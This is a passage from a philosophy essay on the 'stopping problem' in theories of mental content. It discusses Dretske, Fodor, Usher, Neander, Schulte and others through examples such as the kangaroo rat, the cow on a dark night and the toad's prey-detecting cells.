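0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

H(0.028) is about 0.18, so R and C share 0.82 bits. To compare R with a single cue, there are two possibilities to consider. If the cue is right, R agrees with it unless both of the others are wrong, so they agree with probability 0.99. If the cue is wrong, R agrees with it only when at least one of the others is wrong too, which has a probability of 0.19. Overall, R agrees with the cue with probability

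0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.91.

H(0.09) is about 0.44, so they share 0.56 bits. But the three cues together determine R, so R shares a full bit with them.

| Arrangement | What R is compared with | Information shared (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | The sensory signal | 0.53 |
| Single chain | The bell | 0.32 |
| Majority of three cues | Any one cue | 0.56 |
| Majority of three cues | The bell | 0.82 |
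| Majority of three cues | All three cues together | 1.00 |

With several channels, R shares more information with the bell than with any single proximal cue, but less than with all the cues combined. Adding more or better cues wouldn't change this, because R can't share more information with the bell than with the combined cues as long as the bell affects R only through them. Using convergence to solve the stopping problem therefore requires a reason not to count the combination as the object.

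It also matters where the channels meet, because convergence helps to exclude only the causes that come before that point. Suppose that the vote takes place in an earlier group of neurons, M, and R copies M with 99% accuracy. R then shares about 0.92 bits with M and 0.77 with the bell. M is a single state, so an objection to combinations doesn't exclude it.

These figures show which cause a theory based on the amount of information would select. Dretske's theory isn't based on the amount, because he distinguishes how much information a signal carries from what information it carries. He says it makes sense to average the amounts in two messages, but not to average the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. On his definition, if he holds fixed that the ear and the bell are both working, the experience can make the ringing and the vibration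 equally certain, so the definition still doesn't select the bell.

### The kangaroo rat

By 1986, in "Misrepresentation", Dretske had added the idea of function. What a state represents now depends on what it is supposed to be a sign of, as well as what it is in fact a sign of. Garson sets out and defends the argument. Dretske concedes that there is no principled answer to what a state represents when an organism has only one way of detecting something, as with a bacterium steered by an internal magnet, but the case is different when an organism has two ways of detecting the same thing.

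In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either a certain image on the retina or a certain pattern of activity in the ear is enough to produce the same internal state, R. Nothing would explain why R was about the image rather than the sound, or about the sound rather than the image. The snake causes both, and it seems to be the only choice that isn't arbitrary. For Dretske, a single sense that picks up two different signs of a snake would also be enough.

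R might instead mean "snake-shaped image or rattling sound", the combination from the numerical example. Dretske saw this problem and replied that some animals can learn new signs. Suppose the rat comes to associate a smell with rattlesnakes, so that the smell alone produces R. The list of causes then includes an image, a sound and a smell, and it may grow again. If R had the same function before and after the rat learned the smell, that function must be to indicate the thing that all of these are signs of, rather than the causes on the old list or the new one.

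Dretske separates two kinds of meaning. A state naturally means what it reliably indicates, and this changes whenever the rat learns a new cue. It functionally means what it has the job of indicating. He thinks this stays the same because the mechanism keeps serving the rat's lifelong need to avoid snakes, and learning makes the rat better at avoiding them. Functional meaning also makes error possible. A recording of a rattle can produce R when there is no snake, and then R is false, whereas it would be true if it meant "image or sound or smell".

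The argument is convincing against any particular list of cues, but less convincing against a junction like M. If sights, sounds and smells all reach R through one group of neurons, the rat can learn a hundred new cues and that group will still be the last step before R. One could reply that M represents the snake and R merely passes the message on, but this assumes that R inherits M's object, when the question is why R isn't about M.

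### Can a list stay the same while the rat learns?

Several philosophers doubt that the learning answer works. In the comments on *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, Dan Ryder questions the assumption that R keeps a single function. People often refine a concept as they learn, as when a student who has confused mass with weight comes to distinguish them, and this may change what the concept is about. If a mechanism continues to serve the same need, it follows only that it still has the function of serving that need, not that it still indicates the same thing, since there may be many ways to serve the need.

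Ryder also thinks that if learning only adds cues, the full list of everything the rat will ever respond to stays the same throughout its life. The post's author had suggested that this list might be infinite and that some cues might drop off it, but Ryder doubts that it is infinite rather than just very long. If the rat does stop responding to some sound, we could say that R used to mean "this sound or that image" and now means something narrower, or that R meant "snake" all along and the rat has stopped making a particular mistake. Dretske needs the second description to be right, but Ryder asks what makes it right.

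Some concepts seem to have an "or" list as their content. "Jade", one of Ryder's examples, applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A simpler rule, that a representation never means an "or" list when a single thing is available, would therefore give the wrong content for "jade".

Schulte's rule is to choose the least disjunctive of the normal causes as the content. Garson suspects that this rule gets the right results but finds it ad hoc, because nothing else in the theory explains why we should follow it. He thinks Dretske doesn't need such a rule. Dretske observes that some animals have mechanisms for learning new cues, and argues that for those animals no fixed list of cues could be the content.

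Garson corrects Dretske on one point. If R has one content that changes with the list of stimuli and another that doesn't, Dretske seems to choose the second by stipulation. Garson says Dretske should have denied that R ever has the changing content, even for one rat at one moment. In teleosemantics, content depends on function, and the species has no mechanism with the function of producing R in response to a particular list of stimuli. It has a mechanism for producing R in response to whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits. Ryder's longest list isn't the content either, because the mechanism wasn't selected for responding to the particular cues that one rat will happen to learn.

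But "whatever stimuli the rat's learning recruits" still describes something proximal. R could mean that one of the recruited cues is present, whichever those turn out to be. That content isn't a finite list of cues, and it stays the same as the rat learns. Whether R means this or "snake" can affect whether R is true. Suppose that a rat has accidentally learned to respond to the smell of a harmless plant. When it smells the plant, R is false if it means "snake" but true if it means "recruited cue". To exclude the second reading, Garson would need to say that the mechanism's function is to recruit cues that go with snakes, and that R indicates the snakes and not the cues. That may well be right, but it depends on how natural selection gives mechanisms their functions, not on the list being open-ended.

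Garson names Barry Loewer, Daniel Dennett and Karen Neander among Dretske's critics. According to *Information and Content*, Loewer's concern is how to interpret the probabilities in Dretske's definition of information. For example, the doorbell's sound makes it certain that someone is pressing the button if we hold fixed that the wires are working, but not if we allow for a short circuit. Dretske admits that what counts as fixed is partly a pragmatic matter. So even what R naturally means may depend partly on the choices of the people describing the rat, which is awkward for a theory that is supposed to explain meaning without relying on anyone's thoughts.

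Dennett also endorses Fodor's complaint that a theory based on learning must specify when a state has finished acquiring its meaning, because only then can the state be wrong. If a young rat responds to a garden hose, it might be mistaking the hose for a snake, or R might still be acquiring its meaning. Any line between the learning period and what follows looks arbitrary. Dennett agrees with Fodor, too, that the theory cannot explain the meaning of states an animal is born with. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned anything about them. Dretske accepted this consequence and concluded that there are no innate beliefs. Garson's version seems to do better on both points, because a species can have a mechanism with a function before any individual has learned to use it.

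Dennett also doubts that functions are definite enough for Dretske's purposes. Suppose someone moves an American drinks machine to Panama, where a local coin happens to match the quarter in size and weight. Whether the machine now detects quarters or Panamanian coins depends on what its owners chose it for, and if they made no choice, no further fact settles the question. Dennett takes the same view of animals and people, with natural selection in place of the owners. Where two accounts of a mechanism's function are equally well supported, he thinks there is no fact about which is correct. If "snake" and "recruited cue" are equally well supported in the rat's case, the stopping problem has no solution there. That might be tolerable for a rat, but it is harder to accept for the person at the gate, who certainly seems to be thinking about a cow and not about her own visual cues.

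Slater's *Naturalizing Semantics* also argues that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't explain the kind of misrepresentation found in beliefs. Together, the objections suggest that convergence and learning rule out the individual channels but can't single out the snake unless the function already concerns snakes.

### Theories that choose the best correlation

Other philosophers and cognitive scientists have kept the idea of information but dropped the requirement of certainty. Artiga and Sebastián discuss three such theories in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. Neuroscientists often decide what a cell represents by finding the stimulus that makes it respond most strongly, and these theories are appealing partly because they turn that practice into a definition.

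Marius Usher's theory, from 2001, has two conditions. A state R represents a thing S if

1. P(R | S) is higher than the probability of R given any other thing, and
2. P(S | R) is higher than the probability of S given any other representation.

Suppose a brain state sometimes occurs when a wolf or a fat cat is present, but dogs are more likely than anything else to produce it. It then meets the first condition for representing dogs. The second condition is meant to exclude states that respond to mammals in general, because a state that responds mainly to dogs is a better sign that a dog is present. In Chris Eliasmith's similar theory, a state represents the set of causally related events with which it has the highest statistical dependence, meaning that the state and those events change each other's probability the most. Robert Rupert uses only the first kind of probability, and only for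 natural kinds. For him, a state represents the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it.

All three theories allow for occasional error, since a wolf can cause the dog state without being what it represents. But Artiga and Sebastián argue that the theories make a different mistake, which they call wrong distality attribution. The theories do settle which cause in the chain a state represents, but the cause they specify is too close to the state.

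Their main example is the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that researchers usually take to represent faces. When a face is in view, certain groups of cells in the thalamus, on the route from the eye to the face area, are also active. A state in the face area that correlates well with faces will normally correlate even better with this earlier activity. On Usher's theory, the state then doesn't represent faces, because the thalamic activity makes it more probable than faces do. Usher's second condition might also stop the state from representing the thalamic activity, if another part of the brain is a better sign of that activity. The state would then represent neither, because faces would still fail the first condition.

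Even if a theory excludes events in the brain as what a representation is about, rival candidates remain outside the brain. People recognise faces by detecting things that look like faces, including masks and good photographs. The resulting mental state therefore probably correlates at least as well with things that look like faces as with faces.

Sebastián and Artiga made a related argument earlier, in *Information and Metacognition*. The visual system processes colour and motion separately, then combines them in a state that represents, say, a red moving object. They claim that this state correlates at least as well with the earlier motion state as with red moving objects, so on Usher's theory it would represent the motion state. This claim seems doubtful, because the motion state also occurs when something green moves past, and the red-and-moving state doesn't follow. A better rival to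 the object is the combination of the motion state and the colour state, which together lead to the later state more reliably than either does alone. As with the three cues, a representation can correlate better with the object than with any single proximal cause, but better still with several of those causes together. Eliasmith can't easily exclude such combinations, because his definition refers to sets of events.

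Eliasmith admits that a neural state probably depends most on another neural state that drives it, not on anything outside the brain. He therefore requires that the object not be connected to the state by the brain's own computations. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many researchers define computations as operations on representations, so we would have to know what the states represent before applying this condition. The condition also excludes too much, because some brain states seem to represent others, as when someone notices that she is seeing red. And it doesn't exclude light, or things that merely look like faces, since these are outside the brain.

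Rupert's restriction to natural kinds leads to a dilemma. If particles of light and types of neural state are natural kinds, the state in the face area may represent one of them. If they aren't, no state of this sort could represent them, although physicists and neuroscientists think about them. Artiga and Sebastián expect Rupert to face the first problem, because he counts anything useful to a successful science as a natural kind, provided that the science doesn't itself deal with representations.

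| Theory | Verdict that Artiga and Sebastián reject |
|---|---|
| Usher | A state in the face area represents earlier brain activity, or face-looking things, and not faces |
| Eliasmith, without his extra condition | The same |
| Eliasmith, with his extra condition | Face-looking things and light are still candidates, and no state can represent a brain state from which the brain computes it |
| Rupert | The state represents light or neural activity if these are natural kinds; if not, nothing of this sort ever represents them |

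A defender could accept one of these verdicts for simple animals. Some harmless droneflies look very much like honeybees, and predators avoid both. If bees and droneflies produce the predator's state equally often, Usher's first condition can't favour bees, and the state may represent only "bee-looking thing". Artiga and Sebastián reply that people can think about bees even where most of the insects they call bees are droneflies. They also object that, on this view, content would depend on irrelevant statistics about the environment.

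Choosing the best correlation can also go wrong in the other direction. Sebastián and Artiga imagine a state that represents that one is seeing red. Suppose that something else, which usually accompanies red things, can also trigger this state. The state might then correlate better with red things than with seeing red, so on Usher's theory it would be about red things. It would be odd if people's ability to think about their own experiences depended on such a coincidence.

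Brian Skyrms describes the content of a signal as a list of numbers, one for each possible state of the world, instead of picking out a single state. The number for a state S is log₂ [P(S | R) / P(S)], which measures how much the signal R raises or lowers the probability of S. Sebastián and Artiga ask whether the list should include states of the brain. If it doesn't, no representation could be about another representation. If it does, a state that represents a red object and a state that represents the seeing of red may have very similar lists, and we couldn't tell from the numbers which is which.

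Artiga and Sebastián suggest that these theories need the idea of function. A state might correlate best with activity in the thalamus and still have the function of representing faces. They add that this would be a problem for anyone who wants to explain content in terms of information. If function overrides correlation whenever the two would assign different contents, it isn't clear that correlation helps determine content at all. The kangaroo rat raises the same doubt. Its internal state must correlate with snakes to some degree to help the rat avoid them, but that correlation can be weaker than the one with the rat's own sensory cues.

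## The cow, the horse and Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor tried to explain content without appealing to functions. He published his theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in "A Theory of Content" (1990). Different things can cause the same thought, and the theory is meant to explain the thought's content by which of these causal connections depend on which others.

Fodor originally proposed the theory to solve the disjunction problem. Suppose someone sees a horse on a dark night and thinks "there's a cow". According to Fodor, horses cause this thought only because cows do, which is why it means "cow" and not "cow or horse". The horse triggers the thought by looking like a cow, and looking like a cow wouldn't trigger it if cows themselves didn't. The dependence runs only one way, because if she learned to tell the animals apart in the dark, horses would stop causing the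 thought but cows would still cause it. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence.

Things other than cows can also cause the thought "cow" without any mistake. A question about where milk comes from can make someone think of cows, but again only because cows can cause that thought. Fodor calls this robustness. *Fodor*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains it as the way a thought can mean "cow" even though other things sometimes cause it.

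The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal theories gives the theory as three conditions. Applied to a type of thought C, they say that C means "cow" if

1. it is a law that cows cause C;
2. whenever things that aren't cows cause C, their doing so depends asymmetrically on cows causing C; and
3. this dependence holds at a single time, whichever connection came first.

The laws in Fodor's theory are looser than those of physics, so cows needn't cause the thought of a cow every time. Hilary Putnam, in his Gifford lecture *A Theory of Reference*, compares these laws to a geologist's claim that, other things being equal, one kind of rock lies below another.

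If L(cow) is the law that cows cause C, and L(horse) is the law that horses do, the second condition requires that

- if L(cow) failed, L(horse) would fail too; and
- it is not the case that, if L(horse) failed, L(cow) would fail too.

Fodor added the third condition because of examples like Pavlov's dogs. A dog salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate first, but salivating doesn't mean "food". Under the third condition, one law depends on another only if breaking the second now would immediately break the first.

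### Which link to break

Robert Cummins, in *Covariance II*, doubts that the two conditional claims hold as Fodor needs. His example involves mice and shrews, but the same point applies to cows and horses. Both animals cause the thought through an appearance, which we can call the cowish look. Three links could break.

| Change | Do cows still cause the thought? | Do horses? |
|---|---|---|
| The cowish look stops triggering the thought | No | No |
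| Horses stop looking cowish | Yes | No |
| Cows stop looking cowish | No | Yes |

Fodor needs the first change when he asks what would happen if cows didn't cause the thought, and the second when he asks the same about horses. If he used the third change for cows, the link between horses and the thought would no longer depend on the link between cows and the thought. If he used the first change for horses, the two links would depend on each other equally. Cummins objects that a theory with a different rule for each question doesn't explain why the thought means "cow", even if it gives the right answer.

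Fodor could reply that there is only one rule, which is to imagine the smallest change that breaks the law. To stop horses from causing the thought "cow", the person at the gate need only look more carefully. To stop cows from causing it, changing her is a smaller change than altering how every cow looks. This reply works when people could learn to tell the animals apart. But Cummins points out that learning about shrews might just make people unsure whenever they saw a shrew or a mouse. Anything that stopped shrews from causing the thought "mouse" would then stop mice from causing it too, although the thought might still mean "mouse".

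Putnam has a similar objection about the word "soldier". Both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause people to say it. For pretenders never to have this effect, everyone would have to be able to spot them infallibly, which is a very large change. A smaller change would be for the word to mean something else, but then real soldiers wouldn't cause people to say it either. The dependence would therefore run both ways, even though "soldier" doesn't mean "soldier or pretender".

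Putnam's example of the word "superbillionaire" raises a different difficulty. Suppose people use it for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars, but the few superbillionaires hide their wealth and never use the word themselves. The word refers to them although none of them has ever caused anyone to say it. Fodor could say that the theory doesn't apply to words with definitions. Putnam replies that we can't tell which words have definitions until we have interpreted the language, which is what the theory was supposed to help explain.

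### Does the dependence rest on meaning?

If C is a pattern of brain activity, it is puzzling why a horse should be able to produce it only because cows can. Fodor can't give the obvious explanation, that C means "cow" and people sometimes mistake horses for cows, because the dependence is supposed to give C its meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, several philosophers have made this objection. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a related one in 1994, that a well-placed electrode could presumably produce C whether or not cows could. If so, C and most other thoughts fail the second condition.

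Fodor responded to a similar worry, about how protons cause thoughts of protons, by saying that the causal connection only has to exist. People may need a lot of knowledge and inference to detect protons, but a theory of content needn't mention any of it. He could likewise say that the dependence between cows and horses only has to exist, whatever produces it.

Cummins compares Fodor's account to explaining temperature by the amount of "caloric" in a thing, and then defining caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition isn't circular, but it doesn't tell us what caloric is. The comparison seems fair, because although Fodor can state his conditions without using the word "meaning", if the dependence exists only because C already means "cow", it can't be what gives C that meaning.

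### The retinal image

The theory faces the stopping problem as soon as we apply it to the cow's causal chain. Suppose, unrealistically, that cows can cause the thought only by producing one type of retinal image. If that image stopped triggering the thought, cows would no longer cause it. But if cows came to look different, they would stop causing the thought, while the image would still trigger it whenever something else produced the image. L(cow) therefore depends on L(image), but not vice versa, so by Fodor's own test the thought is about the image. Considering only the smallest change doesn't help, because any change that breaks L(image) also breaks L(cow).

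Fodor replies in "A Theory of Content" that no single type of image is required. The person at the gate can recognise a cow from the front or the side, by its moo or by its smell. If any one of these stopped working, cows would still cause the thought in other ways, so L(cow) doesn't depend on a law about any particular image.

Fodor denies that the thought of a cow depends on the whole set of images, sounds and smells that can cause it. He argues that this set is open-ended, because with the right background knowledge, almost anything could make someone think of a cow, such as a hoofprint, a distant bell or a remark from a neighbour. Dretske made a similar point about animals that learn new cues, but Fodor's version relies on the assumption that "image A or image B or sound C or …" doesn't pick out a property that can figure in a law of nature. If no law connects the set to the thought,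 the thought can't be about the set.

This assumption is plausible for a mere list, but the items on the list may have something in common. Fodor himself argued for many years, as Putnam notes with approval, that sciences such as geology and psychology can't be limited to concepts definable in terms of physics. There can be geological laws about mountains even though mountains don't share a single physical structure. Similarly, looking like a cow might be a genuine property even if nobody could list all the retinal images that have it. If it can figure in a law, there is again a single link between cows and the visual thought, and the dependence runs the wrong way. Fodor's best response is probably that cow-like views, hoofprints and neighbours' remarks have nothing in common except being signs of cows. That seems right for the full range of evidence, but less so for someone whose only evidence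 is what cows look like.

The reply also doesn't rule out a late stage in the brain as the thing the thought is about. As with the kangaroo rat, all the routes from cows to the thought may pass through one group of neurons. If activity in that group stopped triggering the thought, cows would stop causing it too, but if cows lost their usual effects on the senses, the activity would still trigger the thought. By Fodor's test, the thought would then be about the activity in those neurons rather than about cows.

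Excluding the images also doesn't show that the thought is about cows. The second condition requires that each image's power to cause the thought depend on L(cow). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that one could break L(cow) by changing how cows look, sound and smell, without affecting what the old images and sounds do. With many routes to the thought, there may be no single law on which all the others depend, and then the theory gives the thought no content.

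Fodor could again say that we should imagine a change in the person, not in the cows. Suppose she stopped having the thought in response to cows, however she encountered them. The images and sounds would presumably stop triggering it too, whereas any one of them could stop triggering it without breaking L(cow). L(cow) would then be the fundamental law, as Fodor wants. But it's hard to say what single change in her would disconnect the thought from side views, moos and hoofprints at once. One answer is that the thought would no longer mean "cow", but Fodor can't say that. Another is that the neurons through which all the routes pass would stop working, but then the fundamental law would be the one about those neurons.

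Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, also dispute Fodor's reasons for denying that his theory selects proximal causes. The open-endedness reply seems to exclude each particular image or sound, but it doesn't exclude a property they share or a stage in the brain where their effects all converge.

### The cow's mother and the history of a word

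The theory looks more promising when it has to rule out remote causes, for example to explain why the thought doesn't mean "mother of a cow". If cows didn't cause the thought, their mothers couldn't cause it through them. But cows without mothers, if there were any, would still cause it. So the mothers' link to the thought depends on the cows' link and not the reverse, as the theory requires and as in Dretske's doorbell test.

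But this result requires us to break the link between mothers and cows. Suppose we instead make the smallest change that stops mothers from causing the thought. One person never learning to recognise cows is a much smaller change than every cow having no mother. But then cows wouldn't cause the thought either, so the dependence would run both ways. Fodor could say that we should always break the first link on each cause's own route to the thought. This gives the right result for mothers but the wrong one for horses, because horses would still trigger the thought if cows stopped looking cowish.

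Putnam describes a remote cause that is harder to exclude. English speakers say "cat" partly because earlier speakers did. Without the influence of those earlier speakers, "cat" probably wouldn't be an English word, so cats wouldn't cause anyone to say it. But if cats didn't cause people to say it, earlier speakers still could, because the word might mean something else. The link between cats and the word therefore depends asymmetrically on the past behaviour of English speakers, which makes that behaviour the fundamental cause.

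Putnam expects Fodor to reply that past speakers aren't a cause in the ordinary sense. When a pressure cooker explodes, we say the cause was a stuck valve, not the lack of holes in the pot, although the explosion needed both. But what we call the cause depends on our interests, and an interest is already about something. Fodor could instead say that the history of English helps to cause every English word, so it isn't specific enough to be what "cat" refers to. This would exclude the history of English as a whole, but not earlier uses of the word "cat".

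The theory also explains only how representations can be about kinds of thing, not about individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that laws connect properties, and that no law connects a representation to an individual. So even if the theory can explain why Lucy has thoughts about moose, it can't explain why she is thinking about Mandy and not Mandy's mother.

### Gates and the parts of a cow

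Gary Gates argued that theories based on information can't solve Quine's problem about rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. In a comment on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Daniel Weiskopf says that Gates made the argument in his dissertation and in a paper, "The Price of Information". In Fodor's terms, any change that stopped cows from causing the thought would stop undetached cow parts from causing it, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, Fodor's conditions don't allow the thought to mean either.

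According to Weiskopf, the third chapter of *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) is Fodor's answer to the dissertation. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (Brook and Stainton 1997) describes the book as an attempt to reconcile a computational view of thinking with the view that content consists only of causal or lawful relations. Fodor's reply was, roughly, that the inferences people make with words like "and" can distinguish whole things from their parts when causes can't. Weiskopf thinks Gates makes a good case that neither this solution nor its most plausible variants work.

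In the same discussion, Dan Ryder replies that some properties are more natural than others for explaining what causes what. Physicists say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. If this difference is objective, a theory of content can use it to choose cows over undetached cow parts. Weiskopf doubts that such strong assumptions about which properties can determine content are justified in a theory of this sort. But Fodor already needs an assumption of this kind to exclude open-ended lists of images.

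Even if Ryder is right, his reply doesn't solve the stopping problem. It may favour cows over undetached cow parts, but a particular type of activity in a group of neurons could be just as natural a property as being a cow.

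## The toad's prey detector and theories based on selected response

Teleosemantics explains mental content in terms of biological function, which Fodor kept out of his theory. Its proponents often test it on the toad, because biologists know in some detail how a toad's brain picks out prey. In the version that has produced the most discussion of the stopping problem, a perceptual state represents whatever natural selection favoured the animal's senses for responding to.

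### What makes a toad snap

When a worm crawls past, a hungry toad turns towards it and snaps. The German biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert tested what the toad responds to by moving cardboard strips past it in place of worms. A small strip that moves in the direction of its own length, as a worm does, sets off hunting. The same strip held upright, so that it moves at right angles to its length, is much less effective. Ewert also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that handles vision, and found that one class, called T5(2), has a similar preference. Activity in these cells usually leads the toad to try to catch something.

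So things that aren't worms, or even food, can activate the cells. Balthazar adds in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that food activates them only if it is small, elongated and moving lengthwise.

Research on frogs bears on a different question, whether the animal responds to the object or to its image. Adams and Maher quote a summary of this work in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*. Around 1960, scientists thought that the frog's feeding response depended almost solely on retinal cells that respond to small, dark, moving spots, which they nicknamed "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore small spots on the retina if large, distant objects cause them, but do respond to large spots if small, nearby objects cause them. The frog seems to respond to the object's real size, at least to a large extent.

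### Neander's response functions

Karen Neander developed the theory in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). It covers only sensory perception, so it doesn't apply to beliefs or to thoughts about absent friends. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes the system to do something. The system has a response function if natural selection favoured systems of its type partly because they responded in that way. A perceptual state represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to.

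1. In ancestral toads, small, elongated things moving lengthwise caused the visual system to activate the T5(2) cells.
2. This helps to explain why natural selection favoured that kind of visual system, since such things were often food.
3. So the visual system has the function of activating these cells in response to such things.
4. So activity in the cells represents that such a thing is present.

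The worm was also food, so Neander needs a reason why the toad's state doesn't represent that. She uses a test for which property of an event causes a result. The event causes the result because of property D rather than property Q if the result would still have happened with D but not Q, and would not have happened with Q but not D. The toad's cells respond to cardboard of the right shape, which isn't food, but not to food of the wrong shape. The state therefore represents the visible property, the shape and movement, which settles the vertical problem.

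On this view, a toad that snaps at a strip of cardboard isn't misperceiving it, because the strip really is small, elongated and moving. Some philosophers worry that this leaves too little room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories replies that the theory still allows some error. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its visual state then represents something small when the object in front of it is large.

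Neander's test can't exclude the retinal image because it compares properties of a single event, and the worm crawling past and the image moving across the retina are two different events. Extending the test to cover both events would favor the image over the worm, because the cells would respond to an image without a worm but not to a worm that cast no image.

### Doing one thing by doing another

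A toad responds to worms by responding to the light they reflect and to the images this light forms on its retina. Neander accepts that natural selection favoured the visual system for all of these responses. She holds that when a system is selected for doing one thing by doing another, it is selected for both. Hearts, for example, pump blood by contracting, and they have the function of doing both. So the toad's visual system has the function of responding to a pattern of light, a retinal image and the activity of earlier nerve cells, as well as to the worm. If having the function of responding to something is enough for representing it, the T5(2) state represents all of them.

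To prevent this, Neander added a second condition, which relies on an asymmetry between the worm and the links that follow it. Garson describes the asymmetry in terms of information, which Neander defines causally, so that an effect carries information about its cause but not the reverse. The retinal image therefore carries information about the worm, but the worm carries none about the image. When two candidates are related in this way, the content is the one that the other carries information about, which here is the worm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the condition in terms of means and ends. Natural selection favoured responding to the image as a means of responding to the worm, and not the other way around.

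In either form, the condition rules out the retina as what the toad's state represents, but something must also rule out causes further back than the worm. The worm's parents presumably aren't candidates, because a worm without parents would have fed a toad just as well, so the parents don't help explain why natural selection favoured toads that respond to worms. The worm's food value isn't a candidate either, because it doesn't cause the worm's shape, so the toad's eyes aren't sensitive to it.

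This second safeguard fails for Schulte's imaginary insect, which turns red whenever it eats potassium. Here the hidden property causes the visible one, so the red carries information about the potassium, and a toad responds to the potassium by responding to the red. Natural selection favoured this response because the toads need potassium. By Neander's condition, the toad's visual state then represents potassium, although she holds that such states represent surface properties like colour and shape.

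The example is imaginary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schulte thinks similar trouble arises in actual cases, such as smell. The entry also says that Price and Artiga have questioned whether the added condition is consistent with Neander's basic idea, though Schulte thinks it is. His example suggests to me a simpler objection. The means–end version treats both the image and the redness as steps towards something that matters more to the toad, so it doesn't explain why perception should represent one and not the other.

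### Schulte's three conditions

In *Perceiving the World Outside*, Schulte (2018) keeps the response functions and replaces Neander's extra condition with three of his own. The first is that a constancy mechanism must produce the state. The frog experiments suggest that such a mechanism can give the same output for objects of the same real size while the size of the retinal image varies.

Schulte's example is an elongated object 1 cm high. A toad's T5(2) cells normally respond to it both when it is far enough away to fill 2 degrees of the visual field and when it is close enough to fill 32 degrees. An object of height h that fills an angle θ is at a distance of

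d = h / (2 tan(θ/2)).

For 2 degrees this gives 1 / (2 × 0.0175), or about 29 cm, and for 32 degrees it gives 1 / (2 × 0.287), or about 1.7 cm. A toad that relied on the image alone would misjudge size badly. By the same formula, a speck 0.6 mm high fills 2 degrees at 1.7 cm, and something 16 cm high fills 32 degrees at 29 cm.

The argument from constancy depends on the idea of a normal cause, which is the type of cause that triggered the state on the past occasions that led natural selection to favour the system. Schulte counts something as a normal cause only if it was present on all of those occasions, an assumption Balthazar calls the Breadth Requirement. Ancestral toads caught prey at different distances, so the size of the image varied, but a small, elongated, moving object was always present. The visual system therefore has the function of responding to the object, but not to any particular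 image.

This still leaves a disjunctive cause, since an image of 2 degrees, or 3, or 4, and so on up to 32, was present every time. Schulte's second condition, naturalness, excludes it by allowing only the least disjunctive of the normal causes. His third, immediacy, breaks any remaining tie, such as between the insect's redness and its potassium, in favor of the cause closest to the perceptual state.

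| Candidate | Result under Schulte's conditions |
|---|---|
| An image 2 degrees high | Not a normal cause, because close prey produced larger images |
| An image of 2 degrees, or 3, or 4, and so on | Always present, but too disjunctive |
| A small, elongated object moving lengthwise | The content |
| A hidden cause of the visible property, such as potassium | Always present and natural, but less immediate |

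The order of the conditions matters. The immediacy condition selects whichever remaining candidate is closest to the state, so it selects the worm only if the other conditions have already ruled out every proximal candidate.

As with Dretske's and Fodor's theories, a late stage in the brain might qualify as the content, since its activity would have been present every time and isn't a list of alternatives. Schulte's definition avoids this result by allowing only "external" states as contents. This restriction is reasonable in a theory about perceiving the outside world, but it doesn't explain why perception isn't about the brain.

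### Garson's objections and Schulte's reply

Two of Garson's three objections came up earlier, one against the naturalness condition and one against treating the potassium case as part of the stopping problem. If he is right about the potassium case, Schulte doesn't need immediacy to handle it, though immediacy could still exclude a worm's parents if they ever became candidates for the content.

Garson's remaining objection is that Schulte's first condition is too narrow. Constancy mechanisms turn many different inputs into one output, but the standard examples, such as size and brightness constancy, each involve a single sense. The kangaroo rat's system for detecting snakes also turns many inputs into one output, but it can use either sight or sound, so Schulte's condition covers only some of the cases. Dretske's argument from many channels covers both kinds of system. Yet Schulte justifies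 his condition with the same reason Dretske gives, that no one input is always present.

Garson compares this to a dispute about knowledge. One philosopher argues that knowledge requires true belief, because nobody can know what is false or what they don't believe. Another argues, for the same reasons, that knowledge requires *justified* true belief. The second philosopher may be right, but those reasons don't support adding "justified". Garson anticipates the reply that Schulte only set out to explain sensory perception. He answers that a more general theory is better, other things being equal, because it can show what different cases have in common. He recommends combining Dretske's solution with Neander's response functions.

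Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms are mistaken. He argues that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable because it faces two fundamental problems, one empirical and one about changing response functions.

Dretske's argument depends on facts about animals, because he excludes the "or" list by appealing to an ability to learn new cues. This ability can explain why the toad's state is about an object's size only if toads can attach new cues to that same state, and an animal might well perceive size without being able to do so. Another worry is that functions may change, since many defenders of teleosemantics think that learning, like natural selection, can create them. If so, the kangaroo rat may acquire a new function with each new cue, and its state could have a different list as its content after each lesson.

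### A population whose light never changed

Balthazar accepts Schulte's general approach and examines how constancy mechanisms work. He begins with what he calls a minor complaint, which involves an imaginary species. Its visual system can track an object's colour in many kinds of light, but all the ancestors that matter for its evolution lived under light that never varied. An object of a given colour always sent the same light to their eyes, which always produced the same visual state, so they never used their capacity for constancy.

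Both the colour and that particular light were present on every occasion that led natural selection to favour the system. The light is therefore a normal cause too, and it isn't a list of alternatives. Descendants might later move to places where the light varies and start using the capacity, but Balthazar assumes that this wouldn't change the function their visual system inherited. So the theory fails to choose the colour over the light. If the two are equally natural, immediacy even favours the light.

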